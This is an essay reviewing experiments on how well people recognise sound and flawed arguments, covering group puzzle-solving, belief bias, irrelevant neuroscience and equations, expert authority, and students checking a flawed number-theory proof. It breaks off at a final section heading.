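People are more likely to be persuaded by a good argument face to face, because they can ask questions and rephrase, but they can also see how confident each speaker is. At the University of Neuchâtel in Switzerland, Trouche and colleagues had students solve the Linda puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. Success rose from 22% to 63%. In 11 of the groups they analysed, at least one member had understood the puzzle beforehand, and all 11 adopted the right answer. In five of these, one person convinced companions who all had the same wrong answer. In four, someone with the wrong answer had been more confident than anyone with the right one.

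Trouche and colleagues excluded one group that had a correct member but still settled on the answer counted as wrong. Its members had argued that "married" and "not married" leave out some people, such as widowers. The exclusion is reasonable, but the group's argument shows that people can dispute the terms of even a logic puzzle.

The students then tackled two new puzzles alone. One had the same structure as the original. The answer to the other was "cannot be determined", so anyone who had only learned to say "yes" would get it wrong. Of the 55 students whose groups had found the right answer to the original puzzle, 31 solved both new ones. Since 19 of the 55 had solved the original unaided, at least 12 of the other 36 must have solved both new puzzles. These 12 understood something they had not understood an hour earlier. The rest may have accepted the answer without quite following it,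 or followed it without seeing how it applied elsewhere.

Trouche and colleagues repeated the experiment with 151 French schoolchildren aged about ten, using arithmetic puzzles. In one, Julie's favourite book is 33rd from the left and 44th from the right on her shelf, and the children had to say how many books she has. The right answer is 76; the tempting answer, 77, counts her favourite twice. On this puzzle and a similar one about birds, 14 of the 15 groups with a correct member adopted the right answer. Children who had heard the right answer in discussion did about as well on new versions of the puzzles as children who had heard the experimenter explain it.

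In the third puzzle, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. He makes €20, but many people say €10. Only 8 of the 13 groups with a correct member adopted the right answer. Knowing which members were right was no better for predicting a group's answer than knowing which members were confident.

The children who got this puzzle right could justify their answer by adding up what the collector paid (€140) and what he received (€160). Their classmates also had a plausible argument: he gained €10, lost €10 by paying €80 for something he had sold for €70, and then gained €10 again. This argument counts the extra €10 he paid twice, first as a loss and again as part of the €80 subtracted to work out the second gain. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the children with the right answer couldn't explain this mistake. They cite earlier research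 in which the share of undergraduates giving the wrong answer fell from 46% to 12% when the puzzle involved two different objects instead of one. A listener who hears both a sound argument and a tempting but wrong one may need someone to explain the flaw in the wrong one, which can be harder than finding the right answer.

Other experiments have found a larger role for confidence. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997), in *The social influence of confidence in group decision making*, had pairs of people solve easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that member's answer, and 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong adopted the wrong answer. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, also found that confidence influenced people's preferences during discussion more than correctness did.

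The results conflict partly because the studies differ in whom they count as having the right answer. On multiple-choice problems, some people pick the right option by luck. They are likely to be unsure and unable to explain their choice, so a partner who ignores them may have heard no good argument to recognize. Trouche and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by counting people as correct only if they also gave a good reason. They also wanted a limiting case, so they chose puzzles on which arguments were most likely to outweigh confidence. Their results show what people can do under favorable conditions, while the earlier results may be closer to what happens in an ordinary meeting.

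Aramovich and Larson also found that when only one person had the right answer but wasn't very confident in it, that person often didn't speak up, so the others had no argument to evaluate. Groups were more likely to go through a solution when their goal encouraged members to learn. A group can apparently address this kind of failure without anyone becoming a better judge.

### When the puzzle is to judge an argument

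In most of these experiments, people first look for an answer and then hear an argument about it. Massolo and Traversi instead gave 115 psychology students in Argentina eight short arguments, four valid and four invalid, and asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises. After answering alone, the students discussed the arguments in groups of four or five.

Accuracy rose only from 71% to 78%. Groups judged the valid arguments better than individuals did, but showed no clear improvement on the invalid ones. Although the problems had provable answers, when just one member of a group started with the right verdict, that person prevailed in only 3 of 11 cases.

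The worst result came from this argument: some mammals are winged animals, all winged animals fly, so some mammals do not fly. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because both premises could be true even if every mammal flew. By Massolo and Traversi's counts, 50 of the 115 students (43%) rejected the argument when working alone, but only 5 of the 24 groups (21%) did. Of the six groups in which three of the five members had started with the right answer, five ended up with the wrong one.

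The belief that some mammals don't fly may explain part of this result, but not all of it. An argument of the same form led to the absurd conclusion that some millionaires do not have much money. About 90% of students working alone rejected that argument, compared with 75% of groups. Discussion seems to have made people worse at judging this form of argument whether or not they believed the conclusion. This may be because "some" in everyday speech suggests "not all", so "some mammals are winged animals" seems to imply that others are not. A student who explains this to the group sounds sensible, while a student who correctly rejects the argument has to defend a technical meaning of a common word. This explanation is a guess, based on only 24 groups and one form of argument.

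### Meeting one's own argument as a stranger's

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, used a trick to test whether laziness explains why people miss faults in their own reasoning. They gave 237 people five short logic problems online, each with five possible answers, and asked them to give a reason for each answer. They then showed each problem again with an answer and argument attributed to another participant, and let people change their own answers.

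On the fourth problem, the screen showed people their own answer and argument as another participant's, and showed an answer they hadn't given as their own. This substituted answer was the valid one for people who had been wrong and the most common invalid one for people who had been right.

When the experimenters revealed the trick afterwards, 53% said they had noticed it. Of the 108 others with usable responses, 56% had rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of the arguments they had written for invalid answers (42 of 64) and 41% of those for valid answers (18 of 44). On the scale from 0.5 to 1, their score is (1 + 0.59 − 0.34) / 2, or about 0.62, which is better than chance but far from good.

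In this experiment, 64% of the people who had given the right answer noticed the swap, compared with 41% of those who had been wrong. Someone who understands a problem is likely to notice when a different answer is presented as their own. The right answers left in the analysis, after excluding those who noticed, therefore probably include many from people who had guessed or had a weak grasp of the problem. This may be one reason participants rejected so many of their own arguments for valid answers. Another is that some of those arguments may have been poor, since "valid" here describes only the answer. In those cases, rejecting the argument was good judgement.

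Some of the improvement in scores came from the swap itself, not from people's evaluation of the arguments. Among those who didn't notice the swap, the share with a valid answer rose from 41% to 62%. But most of them had started with an invalid answer, and the swap credited them with the valid one, so they kept a valid answer if they rejected the argument they were shown. If people had rejected 56% of the arguments regardless of quality, 51% would still have ended up with a valid answer, which accounts for roughly half the improvement.

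The remaining half is still evidence that people judge their own reasoning better when they think it is someone else's, and a second experiment by the same researchers supports this. They asked 174 people for a quick answer, then asked them to give a reason and let them change their answer. Writing the reason hardly helped, since people changed 13% of their valid answers and 17% of their invalid ones. The researchers later showed people their own arguments as if they were a stranger's. Those who didn't notice the swap rejected 69% of their arguments for invalid answers and 43% of those for valid answers. Simply seeing the problem again therefore doesn't explain the improvement.

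Part of the benefit may have come from comparing two answers. People saw only their own answer when they wrote a reason, but they saw two in the final round. Both experiments attributed the argument to a stranger and showed a rival answer at the same time, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. Either way, people knew enough to reject many of the bad arguments they had written a few minutes earlier, so lack of skill alone doesn't easily explain why they wrote them.

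### How a right answer travels

Claidière and colleagues used the Linda puzzle and the bat-and-ball puzzle to study whether people who accept a sound argument can pass it on to others. They split 226 students in Lyon into 12 groups of 11 to 25. In half the groups, students could talk to their neighbours, and in the other half they could only look at their neighbours' answers. The right answer spread quickly through the talking groups, in one case from only 2 of 14 members. In the silent groups, seeing other people's answers did not speed up improvement. One talking group had no correct member when discussion began and never found the answer.

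Claidière and colleagues then tested whether arguments become less convincing as they pass from person to person. They built online chains in which each person read an argument for the right answer to the Linda puzzle from someone earlier in the chain, gave a final answer and wrote an argument for it. After eight generations, the arguments were as convincing as at the start. People did more than copy the arguments they read. When Claidière and colleagues showed people incomplete arguments, such as one saying only that Linda's marital status makes no difference, fewer were convinced (22% instead of 50%). But 18 of the 26 who were convinced then wrote out the full reasoning, including steps they had not been shown.

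The chains favored the correct answer more than real life would, because the experimenters passed on only complete, correct arguments at each generation. Claidière and colleagues also ran a simulation without this selection. In each generation, 10% of people solve the puzzle alone, and everyone else hears one argument from a random member of the previous generation. Let t be the chance that a person who hears the sound argument accepts it and can repeat it. The share p of people who have the sound argument settles where p = 0.1 + 0.9tp, which gives p = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9t).

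In the experiment with complete and incomplete arguments, t was about a third for the complete ones. At that value, the model predicts that only 14% of people would end up with the right answer. Even if t were 0.9, no more than 53% would. Hearing several people helps a lot. If t is 0.5, the share is 18% when everyone hears one argument and about 49% when everyone hears three, because at least one of the three is much more likely to be sound. The model assumes that nobody abandons the right answer, which was true in the printed-argument experiments but not in the Argentine groups.

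For this puzzle, Claidière and colleagues told some people only that 45 out of 50 earlier participants had chosen "yes", and none of those with the wrong answer switched. When they added arguments for both answers, 62% switched. When they gave the same arguments but said that only 5 of the 50 had chosen "yes", 47% switched. The difference between 62% and 47% could easily be due to chance.

Authority was more persuasive. When the experimenters announced the right answer without an argument, 39% of people who had been wrong accepted it, compared with 78% when an argument came with it. Without an argument, most people didn't believe the experimenters, which is surprising because the experimenters had set the puzzle. Of the 22 who accepted the answer on authority alone, only 7 could explain it. None of the other 15 told the next person that the experimenters had given the answer, though that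 would have been a reason to accept it.

Beliefs that people accept on trust may generally be hard to pass on. Mercier and colleagues (2019), in *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*, gave people in the United States and Japan first-hand evidence that they should defer to an expert on a visual task. Most adopted the expert's answer, but only a minority mentioned the expertise when they had to persuade someone else. People who read about the expert's competence instead of seeing it deferred less. Someone who understands an argument can pass on the evidence along with the conclusion. When people pass on only an expert's answer, a lay judge at the end of the chain may not know how good the original source was.

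### Weak performers who grade others

In the experiments so far, the judges knew enough to follow a good argument, even if they hadn't used that knowledge. Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and unaware of it* (1999) includes a test of people who may not have known enough. In Study 3, Cornell University students took a grammar test. Several weeks later, 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter came back and graded five other students' tests.

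The weak students graded less accurately than the strong ones. For each grader, Kruger and Dunning calculated the correlation between the grades and the true scores, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would mean no relation. The average was 0.37 for the weak students and 0.66 for the strong ones, so the weak students had some ability to recognize quality, but much less. After seeing work that was mostly better than their own, they still did not lower their inflated estimates of how they had done.

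Critics have attacked the same work's wider claim that poor performers greatly overrate themselves, now known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. An article in Scientific American uses results from a 20-question logic test. Students in the bottom quarter averaged 10 right answers and those in the top quarter 17, but both groups guessed about 14, so the weakest overestimated themselves and the strongest underestimated themselves. This pattern would also appear if every student had guessed 14 without any insight into their own performance. Sorting people by their score guarantees that the bottom group will look overconfident and the top group too modest. Most people also rate themselves above average, which raises everyone's estimates, including those of the weakest students.

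This criticism doesn't explain the grading result in Study 3. The students graded other people's tests, and Kruger and Dunning compared those grades with the true scores. If luck on the first test had put some graders in the wrong group, the difference between weak and strong graders would have looked smaller, not larger. But the study was small, and students who didn't try hard on the test may not have tried hard at grading either, so low effort could explain part of the gap.

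Grading also differs from the evaluation in the puzzle experiments. The graders saw answers without any reasons for them, so they couldn't learn a rule they didn't already know. People who read an argument about Linda also got an explanation they could check against what they knew. This difference explains much of the apparent conflict between the two sets of results. In their fourth study, Kruger and Dunning gave students problems based on the Wason task, then gave some of them a short lesson in the logic. The lesson gave the weakest of these students the knowledge they had lacked, and they became much better at telling which of their own answers had been right.

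### Problems that need an unfamiliar idea

An explanation can fail when it depends on a concept the listener doesn't have. In a 1993 experiment, Levin and Druyan asked schoolchildren to discuss a physics problem about speed. Solving it requires distinguishing how fast something travels from how fast it turns. Two points on a spinning wheel make the same number of turns per minute, but the outer one covers more distance. Discussion left the children with more wrong answers than before, and confident children often convinced the others.

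Trouche and colleagues argue that this doesn't count against people's ability to recognize a good argument, because the arguments for the wrong answer may have been better given what 13-year-olds know. They treat probability problems in a similar way. Keith Stanovich and Richard West found in 1999 that on some of these problems, arguments for the textbook answer were no more convincing than arguments for the usual wrong one. Experts had disagreed about those problems for years. The defence is fair as a point about psychology, but it excludes the cases in which someone has to judge reasoning from an unfamiliar field, as jurors sometimes must.

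The puzzles are also easier to judge than most real arguments because all the facts are in the question and the whole argument fits in a few lines. The flawed arguments mostly came from people who made an honest and common mistake, or from experimenters imitating one. Nobody was looking for the false argument most likely to convince a particular reader, as a dishonest debater would. These experiments therefore can't show how often people who failed a puzzle would accept a skilful false proof of another wrong answer.

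These experiments show that people with the necessary knowledge can often learn from a sound argument, even when it contradicts a belief they hold confidently. But in the experiments with a single printed argument, about half or more of the people who started out wrong stayed wrong after reading a correct explanation, even though they could add and knew what "married" means. A lack of training may therefore not be the only reason lay judges fail to follow a toxicologist.

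## Experiments that vary wording, speaker and prior belief

Most of the puzzle experiments tried to limit the influence of presentation. To measure that influence, researchers write sound and flawed versions of the same argument and separately vary something that has no bearing on soundness, such as the author's name. With two options for each, there are four combinations. The effect of quality is the difference between sound and flawed arguments, averaged over both presentations. The effect of presentation is the difference between the two presentations, averaged over sound and flawed arguments. The four results also show whether a persuasive presentation makes it harder to tell sound arguments from flawed ones or only makes people more willing to accept both.

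### Conclusions that people already believe

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, measured it with arguments such as this one, slightly reworded: nothing addictive is cheap, some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the premises allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette. The premises do imply that some cigarettes, the cheap ones, are not addictive, which few people believe.

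Evans and colleagues gave 24 students four such arguments each, on different topics, inside short passages written like news articles. They told the students to assume everything in the passage was true and to say whether the conclusion had to follow. The table shows how often the students said it did.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
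| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

Validity raised acceptance by 19 percentage points on average (from 50% to 69%), while believability raised it by 65 (from 27% to 92%). When the conclusion was believable, students accepted valid and invalid arguments equally often, so their discrimination score was 0.5, the same as chance. When it was unbelievable, the score was (1 + 0.46 − 0.08) / 2 = 0.69. Perhaps students examined the reasoning more closely when they doubted the conclusion. But they accepted nearly all the believable arguments, so their answers reveal little about which flaws they noticed. Some may have sensed that a believable argument was weak and accepted it anyway.

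In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (2025), Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann had participants rate how true they thought eight political claims were, then rate the quality of one argument about each claim. Hedrih explains in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (2025) that the good arguments offered statistics or causes, such as a comparison of gun homicide rates in the United States and 22 other rich countries. The bad ones restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. People rated the good arguments higher, but in the first experiment belief affected ratings roughly three times as much as quality did. A second experiment gave the same result even when people rated the arguments before stating their beliefs.

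The size of that ratio depends on which bad arguments the experimenters choose. *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with 152 Americans, used two kinds. Inconsistent arguments put evidence against the conclusion between two pieces of evidence for it. One argument for legal abortion, for example, cited its benefits for women's health, then the objection that it treats human lives as disposable, then bodily autonomy. Authority-based arguments relied mainly on an endorsement, such as President Biden's. On a six-point scale, people rated good arguments 0.79 points above inconsistent ones and 1.45 above authority-based ones. Each step on the seven-point belief scale changed the rating by about 0.325 points, so ratings at the two ends of the scale differed by about 1.95 points (6 × 0.325).

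That makes the largest effect of belief about a third larger than the largest effect of quality. But the 1.95 compares people who find a claim extremely true with people who find it extremely false. Two readers would have to be at least five steps apart, out of a possible six, for their disagreement to matter more than the difference between a good argument and an authority-based one. For readers whose opinions differed by a step or two, argument quality mattered more. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, found a similar pattern among 112 people, with a difference of 1.2 points between the extremes of belief and 0.68 between good and inconsistent arguments.

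People who agree with a conclusion might rate an argument highly because they know other facts that support it. Deans-Browne and Singmann could separate this effect from that of the text because, for each topic, their left-leaning and right-leaning inconsistent arguments contained essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Hedrih reports that left-leaning participants preferred the left-leaning version and right-leaning participants preferred the right-leaning one. The evidence in the arguments can't explain these preferences, because it was almost identical in both versions.

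### Seeing less or demanding less

Belief in a claim could make people worse at telling sound arguments from unsound ones, or just more willing to call an argument sound. Wolfe and Kurby (2016) separated these two effects in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*. They asked 40 students with firm views on whether spanking works and whether television violence causes real violence to judge whether the reason in a one-sentence argument supported its claim. One unsound argument was that television violence causes real violence because children who watch it often comment on the shows.

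Students were more likely to accept an argument, sound or unsound, when they believed its claim, but they were no better or worse at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. For example, a hypothetical student might accept 80% of sound arguments and 40% of unsound ones when she agrees with the claim, and 60% and 20% when she disagrees. Her discrimination score is 0.7 in both cases, but she applies a lower standard when she agrees. In a second experiment, with 118 students, those with no firm view were no better at spotting unsound arguments than those with strong views.

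None of the students were very good at the task, which required no knowledge of the research on spanking or television. In the first experiment, they judged arguments that television violence causes real violence about as well, on average, as a judge with no lean toward accepting or rejecting who accepts 59% of the sound arguments and 41% of the unsound ones. For arguments that it doesn't, the figures would be 66% and 34%.

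The studies of political arguments also found that belief raised the ratings of good and bad arguments by about the same amount. However, this result can depend on how the ratings are analysed. *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2023) sorted people's ratings into "strong" and "weak" and analysed them as yes-or-no judgements. In that analysis, people with stronger beliefs were better at telling good arguments from bad. The data of Evans and colleagues also fit poorly with the idea that belief changes only how strong an argument has to be before people accept it, since their students told valid from invalid arguments only when they doubted the conclusion. The evidence that belief makes people more lenient is much firmer than the evidence on whether it also changes how well they tell good arguments from bad.

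If a judge's beliefs only change how much she demands of an argument, she could correct for them by asking whether she would accept the same reasoning for the opposite conclusion. This would help less if her beliefs stopped her from noticing the flaws.

### Wording that adds nothing

Psychologists have observed that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation is that people have trouble imagining a point of view other than their own. A bad one, that people make more mistakes judging what others know than what they know themselves, only restates the observation. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues took good and bad explanations of 18 such findings and added irrelevant neuroscience to some of the explanations. For this finding, they added that brain scans traced the effect to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge, which doesn't explain why the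 effect happens.

*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarizes Weisberg's results for 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups rated the good explanations above the bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and students, but not to the experts. It made good explanations less satisfying to the experts. The students' result is discouraging because they were studying neuroscience and still reacted much as the novices did.

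Other researchers have since found the effect repeatedly. *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues, 2015) reported it in experiments with 385 students. Adding neuroscience also makes a text longer, so Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins varied length separately in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2015). Length and neuroscience each made explanations more satisfying. Technical terms added nothing to the effect of a plain reference to the brain, which suggests that jargon was not the main cause. According to Väth and colleagues, a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, covering 60 experiments and 13,800 people, found a mild effect on lay readers. The effect was larger on how satisfied people felt with an explanation than on how convincing they found it or on the verdicts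 of mock jurors.

Väth and colleagues got a different result when they ran the test in their own classroom with 887 biology and biochemistry students between 2008 and 2022. Each student rated one explanation of the finding that people overestimate others' knowledge, on a scale from −2 to 2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 without the neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while the bad one scored close to zero either way. The test covered only one of Weisberg's 18 findings, and the pattern became stable only after about 400 students had taken part. In a broader online experiment with 430 people, irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings, mainly among people with less scientific training.

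That online experiment also showed that the quality of an explanation can matter little. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and circular ones 0.20. Väth and colleagues found no clear sign that experts told the two apart better than other people, and even some experienced academics rated circular explanations 2 or 3.

In Weisberg's original experiments, the added neuroscience reduced the difference between ratings of good and bad explanations. Väth and colleagues found no such reduction online. In their experiment, neuroscience raised ratings of both, more like the effect of agreeing with a political claim. A general rise can still change which explanation people choose. When Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins asked 255 people to choose between a good and a bad explanation, people usually chose the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. Someone trying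 to pass off a bad explanation would create this situation by adding neuroscience to it.

Mathematics can have a similar effect. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one in anthropology and one in sociology. He added a sentence to one of the abstracts. It came from an unrelated paper and presented an equation as a model of "sequential effects". People tended to rate the research more highly when its abstract contained the meaningless equation. Eriksson did not find this among people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. The others may have assumed that the equation made sense to somebody, which is usually a fair assumption about a published paper.

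Plain language can also lead readers to think they have checked an argument when they have only understood it. Lisa Scharrer and colleagues reported in 2012 that lay readers agreed more with the claims in easy science texts than with those in texts full of unexplained technical terms. After reading the easy texts, they also felt more confident that they could judge the claims without expert help. A simple text can leave out complications that readers would need to consider, without any sign that they are missing. Yet lay readers need clear language to check technical reasoning at all.

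### Who is speaking

A speaker's manner can affect how well people think they understand something. In 2013, Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed students one of two short videos of the same scientific explanation. In one, the lecturer stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke smoothly without notes. In the other, she slumped, looked away and read haltingly from notes. Students who watched the smooth version expected to remember more, but they did about as well as the others on a test. The experiment did not ask anyone to find a flaw, but a lay judge has to decide whether she has understood an argument well enough to rule on it, and a smooth delivery can apparently make her overestimate her understanding.

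An expert's name can make an argument more persuasive even in mathematics, where arguments are supposed to stand on their own. Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos asked undergraduates and research mathematicians how persuasive they found mathematical arguments, and told only some of them that an argument came from an expert mathematician. In 2009 they reported that, in some cases, both undergraduates and mathematicians found the argument more persuasive with the expert's name attached. They concluded that the name made a difference only when readers were already uncertain about the mathematics. That would be sensible, and it resembles the finding that jurors gave more weight to a scientist's credentials when the testimony was hard to follow.

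People don't defer to just any famous person, though. Deans-Browne and colleagues tested three kinds of political argument, and readers rated the ones based on authority lowest. The researchers were surprised that inconsistent arguments did better, and suggest that readers overlooked the contradictions. Readers may also have had a good reason for their ratings, because an inconsistent argument for legal abortion at least contains evidence about abortion, while a president's support is little evidence that it should be legal. They may also have taken the contrary sentence as a concession to the other side, although the text did not present it as one.

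### Evidence that quality still counts

The clearest positive evidence comes from textbook fallacies, such as treating two options as the only ones or mistaking a correlation for a cause. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri (2022), in *Cognitive miserliness in argument literacy?*, asked 58 Finnish volunteers to classify short arguments as strong or weak. One fallacious argument was that cat owners are more easygoing than other people because petting a cat relieves stress. A reasonable one was that drunk people should not drive because driving requires quick reactions and alcohol slows them. The participants made very few mistakes, though most said they were unfamiliar with terms such as "straw man".

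To test whether careful thinking was responsible, the researchers told 30 people halfway through the experiment to follow their first impressions and 28 to think as carefully as they could. The first group answered about a third faster, yet its error rate rose by only three percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The careful group's error rate didn't change. This was a weak test of real effort, however, because the careful group slowed down by only about 6% and had made too few mistakes to have much room for improvement.

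Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri also recorded the cursor's path as people moved it towards "strong" or "weak". When people gave the wrong answer, the cursor tended to drift towards the right one first. Wrong answers typically took about 12 seconds, compared with 8 for correct answers. The researchers suggest that people had some sense of the right answer even as they chose the wrong one. Alternatively, some arguments may have been harder, which would cause both hesitation and mistakes.

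The experiment used clear cases. Three specialists had rated the original 120 simple, everyday arguments beforehand, and the researchers excluded 38 of them, nearly a third, from the main analysis because at least one specialist found them difficult to assess or the three disagreed. The low error rate therefore shows that people can recognize an obviously bad argument, but it is weaker evidence of how they would handle one that experts find difficult.

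Quality has a smaller effect on whether people accept a claim. In 2024, researchers gave 237 Americans and 231 Britons claims that people had no strong opinion about, such as that computer games improve the sense of direction. Strong statistical evidence described an effect in 78% of 314 people, and weak statistical evidence described one in 35% of 46. Strong expert evidence came from a professor of game research, and weak expert evidence from a professor of linguistics. Strong evidence raised acceptance by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, and weak evidence raised it by 0.15. The difference was clear among the British participants, but among the Americans it could have been due to chance.

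The same researchers combined their results with earlier ones, for a total of 3,345 people in several countries. The correlation between argument quality and acceptance was 0.21, which is unlikely to be due to chance. A correlation of that size is about what would result if 60% of people accepted a claim after reading a strong argument and 40% after reading a weak one, so many people will still accept a claim when the argument for it is weak.

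When researchers asked directly, participants in both countries recognized that the linguist was the less suitable expert. The British rated the relevant professors' expertise at 3.8 out of 5 and the others' at 2.5, and the Americans gave 3.7 and 2.8. Yet the professor's field had only a small effect on whether the British accepted the claims, and no clear effect on whether the Americans did. People mostly didn't use what they knew about the linguist's expertise until someone asked about it. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri also describe a 1996 study by Victoria Shaw, in which people evaluated arguments better when they had to rate the truth of the premises and the strength of the argument separately. Specific questions like these seem more promising than a general instruction to think carefully.

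### When a surface cue deserves some weight

In these experiments, the surface cue is deliberately unrelated to the quality of the argument. Eriksson chose the equation because it was meaningless, so anyone it impressed was making a mistake. Outside the experiment, papers with equations might be better than average in some fields, and a reader who can't judge the content could reasonably take that into account. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues likewise point out that letting prior beliefs affect one's view of an argument isn't necessarily irrational. For example, someone who reads a proof that 1 = 2 should reject it even if she can't find the error.

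How much weight a reader should give a cue or a prior belief depends on how well they can check the argument. For example, a weak reader might accept 90% of sound arguments and 30% of flawed ones, while a strong reader might accept 99% and 1%. The table shows how likely an argument is to be sound after each reader accepts it.

| Chance that the argument is sound, before reading | After the weak reader accepts it | After the strong reader accepts it |
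|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 84% |
| 50% | 75% | 99% |
| 80% | 92% | 99.7% |

The first row might be an argument for a claim the reader has excellent reasons to think false, and the last an argument by an author who is usually right. The row matters much more for a weak reader than for a strong one, because a weak reader's failure to find a flaw is fairly little evidence that the argument is sound. So it is reasonable for mathematicians who are unsure about an argument to give weight to a famous name, and for those who can see that it works to ignore the name.

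The calculation justifies only some belief bias, because it concerns whether the whole argument is sound, including its premises. Evans and colleagues told their students to assume that the premises were true, and Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues asked only how well the evidence supported the conclusion. People who use their beliefs to answer these narrower questions can end up counting those beliefs twice. For example, a reader might rate an argument as strong because she agrees with its conclusion, then become more confident in that conclusion because she has found a strong argument, without having learned anything.

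A cue also loses its value when people can easily add it to a bad argument. Suppose 60% of good papers and 30% of bad ones contain an equation. Seeing an equation then doubles the odds that a paper is good. If people who write bad papers learn that equations impress reviewers and add them until 60% of their papers have one, an equation is no longer evidence of quality. A professorship in the relevant field is harder to acquire than an equation or a sentence about the frontal lobe, so it should remain informative for longer. Fluent prose also used to take skill and effort, but AI systems can now write it for sound and unsound arguments alike.

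## Classroom studies of checking proofs and of students judging each other's answers

Mathematical proofs should leave less room for surface cues than most arguments do. The whole argument is on the page, so a reader doesn't have to trust anyone's account of an experiment, and each step must follow from earlier steps or from something already known. Researchers can also pair a true theorem with a flawed proof, and ask people to try proving the theorem before judging other people's attempts.

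### A proof that assumes its conclusion

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, gave students four attempts to prove a theorem that requires only school algebra. The theorem is that for any positive whole number n, if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. For example, 36 is a multiple of 3, and so is 6. Students in an earlier class had written all four attempts for a take-home test. One of them, slightly reworded, goes like this:

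1. Suppose n² is a multiple of 3.
2. Then n = 3m for some positive whole number m.
3. So n² = (3m)² = 9m² = 3(3m²).
4. This is 3m times 3m, so m is a multiple of 3.

Line 4 contains a slip, since m is 1 when n is 3. The writer probably meant n², and with that correction the algebra is right. The serious mistake is in line 2, where the writer asserts that n is a multiple of 3, which the proof was supposed to show. The remaining lines prove only the converse of the theorem, that if n is a multiple of 3, then n² is too.

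If 3 is replaced with 4, the same argument "proves" something false. It starts from n = 4m, finds that n² = 16m² = 4(4m²), and concludes that any number whose square is a multiple of 4 must itself be a multiple of 4. The number 2 is a counterexample, because 2² = 4.

Only one of the four attempts was sound. It starts with a number n that is not a multiple of 3, which must have the form 3k + 1 or 3k + 2. The squares of these are 3(3k² + 2k) + 1 and 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1. Either way, n² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so it isn't a multiple of 3. Another attempt rewrites n² = 3x as n × n = 3x and concludes, without giving a reason, that 3 divides n. The remaining attempt treats odd and even numbers separately, which doesn't help with multiples of 3, and makes several mistakes in the algebra.

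### Eight students judge the four attempts

The judges were eight students at an American university, in the early weeks of a course on proof. Each first tried to prove the theorem, and two succeeded. They then read the four attempted proofs one at a time, thinking aloud, and later went back over all of them. They were right in 15 of their 32 first verdicts and 26 of their 32 final verdicts.

| Attempt | Accepted at first | Unsure at first | Accepted at the end |
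|---|---|---|---|
| Sound proof | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Odd and even numbers | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Missing reason | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Assumed conclusion | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

Selden and Selden liken the first verdicts to chance, which is a little harsh because nine of the 32 were "unsure", an answer the interviewer did not allow at the end. Even at first, the students accepted the sound proof more often (5 of 8 times) than the flawed attempts (8 of 24 times), which gives a discrimination score of about 0.65. By the end, the score was 0.88. The final accuracy of 81% doesn't show how well they did, because a student who rejected everything would have been right 75% of the time.

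Six of the eight students had just failed to prove the theorem, but they could still evaluate proofs of it. All six accepted the sound proof in the end, and they must have rejected the flawed attempts at least 12 times out of 18, even if the other two students made no mistakes. However, only the two who had proved the theorem said that the attempt with the assumed conclusion had proved the converse. One of these two also wrongly thought she saw the same mistake in the attempt about odd and even numbers, apparently because she had made it herself in a false start.

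The students improved with some help from the interviewer, who was also their teacher and who asked questions but never told them which attempts were sound. One student, whom Selden and Selden call KC, at first accepted the attempt that assumes its conclusion. The interviewer asked whether it was good enough and whether she had finished. KC noticed that the last line was about m and not n, and rejected the proof after thinking in silence for 30 seconds. She traced the problem back to line 2 only after the interviewer asked where m had come from, a question that comes close to pointing out the flaw. A teacher's repeated questions can also hint that something is wrong, but suspicion alone can't explain the result, because the students also became more willing to accept the sound proof.

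Some students still misjudged attempts after the questions. One student spent 15 minutes on the attempt about odd and even numbers and objected to an equation that used n for two different numbers. The interviewer suggested that the writer might have meant another letter. The student agreed, renamed the variable, and eventually accepted the whole attempt. The change made the argument look better, but it was still unsound. The only student who still accepted the attempt that assumed its conclusion wrote that it was the easiest for her to understand.

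### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

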